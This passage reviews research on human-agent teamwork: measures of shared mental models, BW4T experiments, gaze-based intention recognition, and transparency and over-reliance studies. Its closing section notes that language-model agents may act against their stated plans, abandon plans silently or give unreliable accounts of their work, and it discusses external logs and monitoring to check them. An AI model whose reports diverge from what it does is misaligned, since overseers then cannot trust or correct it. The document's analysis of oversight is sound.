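sharedness(M) = Σ wₘ × sharedness(m), where m runs over the components of M and the weights wₘ add up to 1.

When Singh and colleagues measured both intentions and world knowledge, they gave each a weight of 0.5. Within each of these, the three kinds of message had a weight of 0.33. Here is the calculation for two agents, Bot 1 and Bot 2, with invented answers:

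| Component | Questions | Matching answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentions | Which room is each bot going to? | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| Intentions | Which colour does each bot intend to collect? | 2 of 2 | 1.00 |
| Intentions | Which block did the team deliver last? | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
| World knowledge | Where are the red, green, pink and blue blocks? | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| World knowledge | Which block did the team pick up last? | 1 of 1 | 1.00 |
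| World knowledge | Who has searched rooms 1, 2, 3 and 4? | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

The result is 0.33 × (0.50 + 1.00 + 1.00) = 0.825 for intentions and 0.33 × (0.25 + 1.00 + 0.25) = 0.495 for world knowledge. The sharedness of the whole model is 0.5 × 0.825 + 0.5 × 0.495 = 0.66. If Bot 1 tells Bot 2 where the other three blocks are, agreement on locations rises to 1.00 and sharedness rises to about 0.78.

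The agreement score depends heavily on the choice of questions. The two agents in the example with 45 questions have an agreement of 0.2, but if Q contains just the nine questions about the task, their agreement is 1. The score also doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, so two bots that both believe the red block is in the same wrong room agree perfectly.

Singh and colleagues report that higher sharedness generally went with faster completion. In team tasks, for instance, the teams that exchanged intentions were the fastest and had the highest sharedness. However, when agents exchanged only one component, the measure covered only the questions about that component. Scores for different teams therefore came from different questions, which weakens the evidence. The messages also changed both sharedness and the agents' behaviour, so the correlation cannot show that agreement itself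 made the teams faster.

The equal weights are also a problem. Jonker and colleagues meant the weights to reflect how relevant each component is in the circumstances. In their pilot experiment with three agents, intentions and world knowledge helped about equally, which would justify equal weights. Singh and colleagues found that the more useful component varied with the task and the team, but they weighted the two equally whenever they measured both. Adjusting the weights until sharedness predicted speed would not solve this unless someone then tested the weights on new teams.

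### Measuring what people share with agents

A researcher can read a software agent's beliefs and goals from a log, but has to rely on indirect and unreliable measures for people. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review, concludes that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures are holding the field back. Psychologists, roboticists and others study similar things under different names and publish in separate literatures. Their methods include interviews, questionnaires, observation and maps of how a person connects concepts. With all of these methods, researchers can measure only what they think to ask about. The questions can also change the answers, since an operator asked how trustworthy an AI system is may become more sceptical of it.

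DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies of shared mental models and found that only methods of measuring the models that capture how people organise their knowledge predicted how the team worked together. Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen considered asking team members how concepts relate to one another, a common method in psychology, but chose simple questions and answers because these are easier to apply to software. A measure that works for both people and agents may therefore leave out the part of human knowledge that matters most for teamwork.

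Newer work has not produced a common standard. *The Five-Factor Perceived Shared Mental Model Scale* (2022) offers a questionnaire for comparing different kinds of teams, but it records only how far people feel they share a model. A dissertation, *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, varies how correct the task model is and how complete the team model is, and measures the effect on decisions.

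### Simulated organisations

In the BW4T experiments, the designers decided in advance which agents would work together and what each could carry. Sonenberg has also worked on how to choose an organisational structure for agents and what they should do when it no longer suits the situation. In *Exploring congruence between organizational structure and task performance*, Dignum, Dignum and Sonenberg (2006) used simulation to study how well an organisation's structure fits its task. They first presented this work at a workshop in 2005. In related work without Sonenberg, *Understanding organizational congruence*, Dignum and Dignum start from the view that some structures clearly suit certain problems better than others, and aim to build tools for evaluating structures under different circumstances.

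An organisation may also have to adapt while it is working. Keogh and Sonenberg (2013), in *Coordination Using Social Policies in Dynamic Agent Organizations*, proposed that designers give agents general social policies, from which the agents create specific commitments to one another as needed. Their examples come from emergency management. In that setting, a policy might require whoever takes charge of a fire to keep the ambulances informed about the roads. If one agent hands over command to another, the new commander takes on this duty without any change to its program. Keogh (2018) continued this work in a thesis on improvisation in agent organisations, which concentrates on problems that nobody can script in detail beforehand.

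## Studies with people on communication, initiative and trust

People decide for themselves what to tell their teammates and whether to rely on what they hear, whereas the software agents in the BW4T simulations sent only the messages their designers had chosen. Sonenberg and her colleagues have studied these choices in experiments with people, though mostly one aspect at a time and seldom with a person and an agent working as a full team.

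### What fast human teams tell each other

Abhizna Butchibabu, Christopher Sparano-Huiban and Julie Shah of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with Sonenberg on a 2016 experiment with 13 teams of four people. No software agents took part. The participants, whose average age was 25, each steered a figure through BW4T, looking for coloured blocks. They sat behind boards, kept silent and picked their messages from menus. Everyone received $10, and the fastest team won another $40.

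The teams did three kinds of task:

| Task | Blocks to deliver | Rules | Time per block | Messages per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 6, all blue | Any order | 15.3 s | 1.4 |
| Medium complexity | 16, in four colours | Two alternating sequences, with one colour per person | 20.7 s | 2.4 |
| High complexity | 6, in five colours | One fixed sequence, with no assigned colours | 26.3 s | 3.4 |

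The researchers then compared the five fastest teams with the five slowest. They called a message *explicit* if it was a command or a request, such as "Where are you?", and *implicit* if it offered information that nobody had asked for. Across all teams, implicit messages were about ten times as common as explicit ones. In the medium- and high-complexity tasks, the fast teams sent implicit messages at a higher rate than the slow teams, and requests made up a smaller share of their messages. In the low-complexity task, there was no significant difference.

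They also divided the implicit messages into *deliberative* messages, which concerned blocks that the team still had to deliver, and *reactive* messages, which were other status updates such as "I am in Room A1". The fast teams sent deliberative messages at a higher rate in the high-complexity task, while the slow teams sent more reactive ones in the low-complexity task. The researchers conclude that people can improve their team's performance by telling teammates their next goal.

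That conclusion goes further than the data. The researchers had lowered their threshold for significance to 0.017 because they were making several comparisons, and the result for deliberative messages (p = 0.039) does not meet it. They also appear to measure rates in messages per second, so if two teams each send one message per block, the faster team will have the higher rate. The share of requests doesn't have this problem, so the evidence that fast teams ask less is stronger. But skill could explain that result too, because skilled players may both move faster and have more attention to spare for their teammates.

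The human study supports giving people information relevant to the next step, whether that is a plan or a fact. It doesn't confirm the simulations' finding that sharing intentions helped agents that might choose the same job, because the message categories differ. "Room A2 contains a yellow block" counted as deliberative in the human study if the team still needed yellow, whereas Singh, Sonenberg and Miller counted the same message as world knowledge.

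The researchers infer little about agent design beyond mentioning possible implications for human-robot teams. Their practical advice is about training people, and they leave open whether such training would work. Butchibabu later studied robots in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Anticipatory communication strategies for human robot team coordination*. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) also starts from the observation that successful human teams share information in anticipation of their teammates' needs. To do the same, a robot needs to estimate what its partner is about to do.

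### Agents that act unasked

In a *mixed-initiative* team, either the person or the agent may start an action or take the lead. Ana's oven program would show initiative if it warned her at six o'clock that the roast and the potatoes were going to need the oven at the same time. A program that only corrects the temperature when the meat gets too hot is reacting.

In a preliminary report at a 2003 workshop, Raymond So and Sonenberg proposed "forward thinking" agents, which use what they know about the present and the likely future to improve what they do now. They sketched an extension of the BDI design to allow this. In *Situation Awareness in Intelligent Agents*, So and Sonenberg (2004) outlined a computational model of *situation awareness*. The term comes from research on pilots and other operators, and covers noticing what is going on, understanding it and projecting what will happen next.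 They thought existing definitions of proactive behaviour weren't detailed enough for rigorous study. Their definition emphasised the reasoning behind the behaviour and how it directs the agent's attention. An agent with limited computing time can't project every consequence of everything it detects, so it has to choose what to examine more closely.

These designs left open the question of when a person would welcome the help. Yorke-Smith, Saadati and colleagues (2009) addressed it in *Like an Intuitive and Courteous Butler*, with a model of a personal assistant for managing tasks. A separate layer of reasoning identifies actions that might help, then determines whether it is appropriate to perform them. This layer draws on a theory of what the user wants, and if that theory is wrong, the assistant will diligently do the wrong thing, as Ana's oven program did.

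### Recognising a plan from a person's gaze

People often look at things before they act on them. In *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (2018), Singh, Miller, Sonenberg and colleagues tested whether a program could use a person's gaze to predict their plans. They used the board game Ticket to Ride, in which players claim railway routes between North American cities to connect the pairs named on their secret tickets.

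The program combines two sources of evidence. It turns the player's gaze into a starting probability for each possible goal, based on how often and how long the player has looked at the relevant parts of the screen. It then uses a planner to judge how well the moves so far fit an efficient plan for each goal. The two combine by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | moves, gaze) ∝ P(moves | goal) × P(goal | gaze).

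The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the program rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a player has claimed the route from Santa Fe to Denver and has been looking at the one from Helena to Seattle. With invented numbers:

| Destination | Fit with moves | Probability from gaze | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 73% |
| Calgary | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 24% |
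| Oklahoma City | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3% |

The moves alone are enough to rule out Oklahoma City, since going there through Denver would be a detour, but the gaze is needed to tell Seattle from Calgary.

Twenty pairs of players took part. In the game that the researchers analysed, one player in each pair could see a live map of where the other was looking. The watched players knew that a device was tracking their eyes but not that their opponents could see the result. The program made predictions about the watched players. A route prediction counted as correct if the actual route was among the ten that the program ranked most likely out of 79. Accuracy was 71% with gaze data and 47% without it. Correct predictions came on average 327 seconds before the move with gaze data, compared with 233 seconds without it. Adding gaze data did not slow the computation.

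The program did worst when players tried to block each other and kept changing their plans. It had no model of blocking, and players' earlier glances became misleading once their plans changed. In one of the 20 games, the program was more accurate without the gaze data.

*Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (2020) improved the model and tested it with 40 players. The new version also predicted players' longer-term goals. Using gaze improved accuracy by 22% and allowed the model to make correct predictions about 90 seconds earlier. When players' gaze was deceptive or only partly related to the game, the combined model was still 9% more accurate than models that used only moves or only gaze.

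In the 2018 study, the researchers made the predictions from recordings after the games, so no agent used them to help anyone. An assistant that can offer only one kind of help at a time also needs its first guess to be right, and with a single guess accuracy fell to 55%. That is much better than the 23% achieved from moves alone, but an assistant acting on every guess would get in the way almost half the time. In a cooperative task, the person could also tell the agent the plan. Gaze would be most useful where people are too busy to do so, provided they agree to let a machine infer plans they have not announced.

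### Trust and the right amount of reliance

An agent's help is of little use if the person ignores it, and may do harm if the person follows it blindly. Research on automation therefore distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. According to an influential account by Lee and See, summarised in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), operators can match their trust to the system's trustworthiness if they have accurate information about its performance, process and purpose. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the agent when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

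Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020), in *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, studied how operators should get such information. Sonenberg was again a co-author. They start from the problem that operators often underuse agents because they don't trust them. A short version of the study, in a volume of workshop papers that Madumal, Singh and colleagues (2018) put together, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI*, describes four levels of transparency based on situation awareness. For an agent that assigns drones to missions, they might look like this:

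- *Level 0*, the decision alone: "Send drone 2."
- *Level 1*, the input as the agent perceives it: "There are strong winds in the north."
- *Level 2*, what the agent infers from the input: "Drone 1 cannot fly there."
- *Level 3*, its predictions and how uncertain they are: "The wind will probably drop within an hour."

In 2004 the aim was to build situation awareness into the agent. Here the operator needs it too, and has to get part of it from the agent.

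The experiment used a simulation with several vehicles. It compared *sequential* transparency, where operators had to step through the explanation in a fixed order, with *demand-driven* transparency, where they asked for the parts they wanted. Operators who could ask trusted the system more, and their performance and the system's usability were as good or better. Their workload was also lower, according to the short version.

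Higher trust is an improvement only if operators had trusted the system too little, as Vered and colleagues assumed. The stable performance suggests that the extra trust did no harm in this task. It would be better to know whether operators became more likely to accept good advice, bad advice, or both. When explanations are given on demand, operators can also stop asking for them, and those who already trust the agent too much have the least reason to ask.

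This result may not conflict with the 2016 study, in which the fast teams relied less on requests. Demand-driven transparency was compared with a fixed sequence that everyone had to sit through, which is not how a good teammate shares information. Neither study tested an agent that volunteers just the fact its operator is about to need.

Three years later, in *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) studied the opposite problem, relying on a system too much. Participants made decisions with automated advice in a version of a game called Coloured Trails and in a simulated radiology task. They received different forms of explanation, based on principles from cognitive psychology. The explanations did not reduce errors from over-reliance and sometimes increased them. However, they made people's decisions faster, and often more accurate, without changing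 how demanding the task felt.

How can accuracy rise if over-reliance does not fall? Suppose a system gives advice on 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 80. These invented figures show a person working with it:

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 60 + 10 = 70 |
| With explanations | 76 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

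With explanations, the person makes two more errors from following bad advice but 16 fewer from rejecting good advice. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of error is. In radiology, for example, two missed tumours could matter more than 16 unnecessary scans.

Explanations often fail to curb over-reliance, perhaps partly because checking them takes effort. In five experiments by other researchers, a total of 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the way out of a maze. How much they over-relied on it depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and on how much money was at stake. On this view, an explanation helps only if it makes the advice easier to check.

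A *contrastive* explanation answers the question "why this option rather than that one?" For example, an agent that recommends a southern route could show a commander who prefers the northern one that the southern route is 20 minutes slower but avoids an ambush. The commander then need not review the agent's whole plan. The University of Melbourne lists a 2025 paper by Sonenberg and colleagues that applies such explanations to tactical decisions with several objectives. The approach suits those decisions because the person may weigh speed against safety differently from the agent. However, the comparison must be accurate, and the person may not think to ask about the option that matters.

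### Whether people and AI do better together

In the invented figures above, the AI system alone would score 80, so adding a person lowers the score without explanations and raises it with them. On yes-or-no questions, a person who has the final say improves on the system only by overruling its wrong advice more often than its right advice.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, a small effect). They did better when people were stronger than the AI at the task and worse when the AI was stronger. They tended to show losses on decision tasks and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

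This weakens the case for teamwork but does not refute it. Most of the experiments were closer to the radiology task than to joint activity, because the AI gave advice and the person accepted or rejected it. They left out teams whose members do different parts of the work, like Ana and her oven program. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, before today's far more capable agents. If a person and an AI together do worse than the AI alone when the AI is the stronger of the two, then better AI will make this happen more often, unless designers change what the person does. A person may still have good reasons to stay in charge, such as responsibility for the outcome, even when that does not improve accuracy.

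### Teams with language-model agents

Sonenberg's early work assumed that agents have explicit goals, as BDI agents do. If such an agent says "I am going to room 6", a designer can check the message against the stored intention that determines its next action. An agent built on a large language model can also write down a goal and a plan, but the model generates each action anew rather than from a stored intention, so its next action may not match the plan.

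In most experiments on transparency, including those by Vered and colleagues, researchers design the explanation and measure how people respond to it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* points out that a generative agent produces both the behaviour and the explanation, so someone has to evaluate the agent's account of its work along with its other output. The paper cites a proposal by Chan and colleagues to monitor agents from outside, with identifiers, activity logs and real-time checks, because nobody can assume that an agent describes itself reliably.

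People who build systems with several such agents want similar records. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), a study of early adopters, participants wanted to trace what information the agents had fetched and why, and which interactions between agents had led to an outcome. They disagreed about how to display this. Some liked the idea of a group chat between the agents, but one objected that "not everything is conversational", and another suggested diagrams of relationships and dependencies.

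In the volume by Madumal and colleagues, Steven Wark and three co-authors describe an older system that turns a log into an explanation. The software lets one operator supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles, and a separate component records which reports, events and programs contributed to each output. When a new intelligence report means that a vehicle may need a different task, the software traces these records and turns them into a short narrated account. The account may leave things out, but it is based on a record of what happened, so the operator doesn't have to rely on the agents' own claims. A log like this can show which document a language-model agent opened, but not why the model then chose as it did.

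Other assumptions in the older theories need the same kind of check. "Planned Team Activity" relied on a fixed list of what each agent can do. A language-model agent may succeed at a job and later fail at a slightly different version, so a list compiled in advance is at best an estimate. Nguyen and Wobcke's platform requires each agent to confirm that it can do its part, but a confident "yes" from a language model is weak evidence that it can. Common ground is affected too, because an agent may acknowledge a change of plan and later act as if the plan had not changed.

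The assumptions about the work itself hold up much better. Two agents that may choose the same job still need to know each other's choices, whatever kind of program they are. People still have limited attention and need to hear about a change before it affects them. Language models make one of Sonenberg's ideas easier to build, since an operator can now ask for an explanation in ordinary words instead of picking from four prepared levels, though the hard part is now checking the answer.

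An observer who cannot read a goal directly can try to infer it from behaviour. Other researchers had used planning methods to recognise the intentions of software agents before Singh and colleagues applied them to people. A supervisor could use the same methods to compare an agent's actions with its stated plan. The methods need a list of possible goals and assume that the agent pursues its goal fairly efficiently. In Ticket to Ride they did worst with players who kept changing their minds, so they would be hard to apply to an agent that abandons its plans without saying so.
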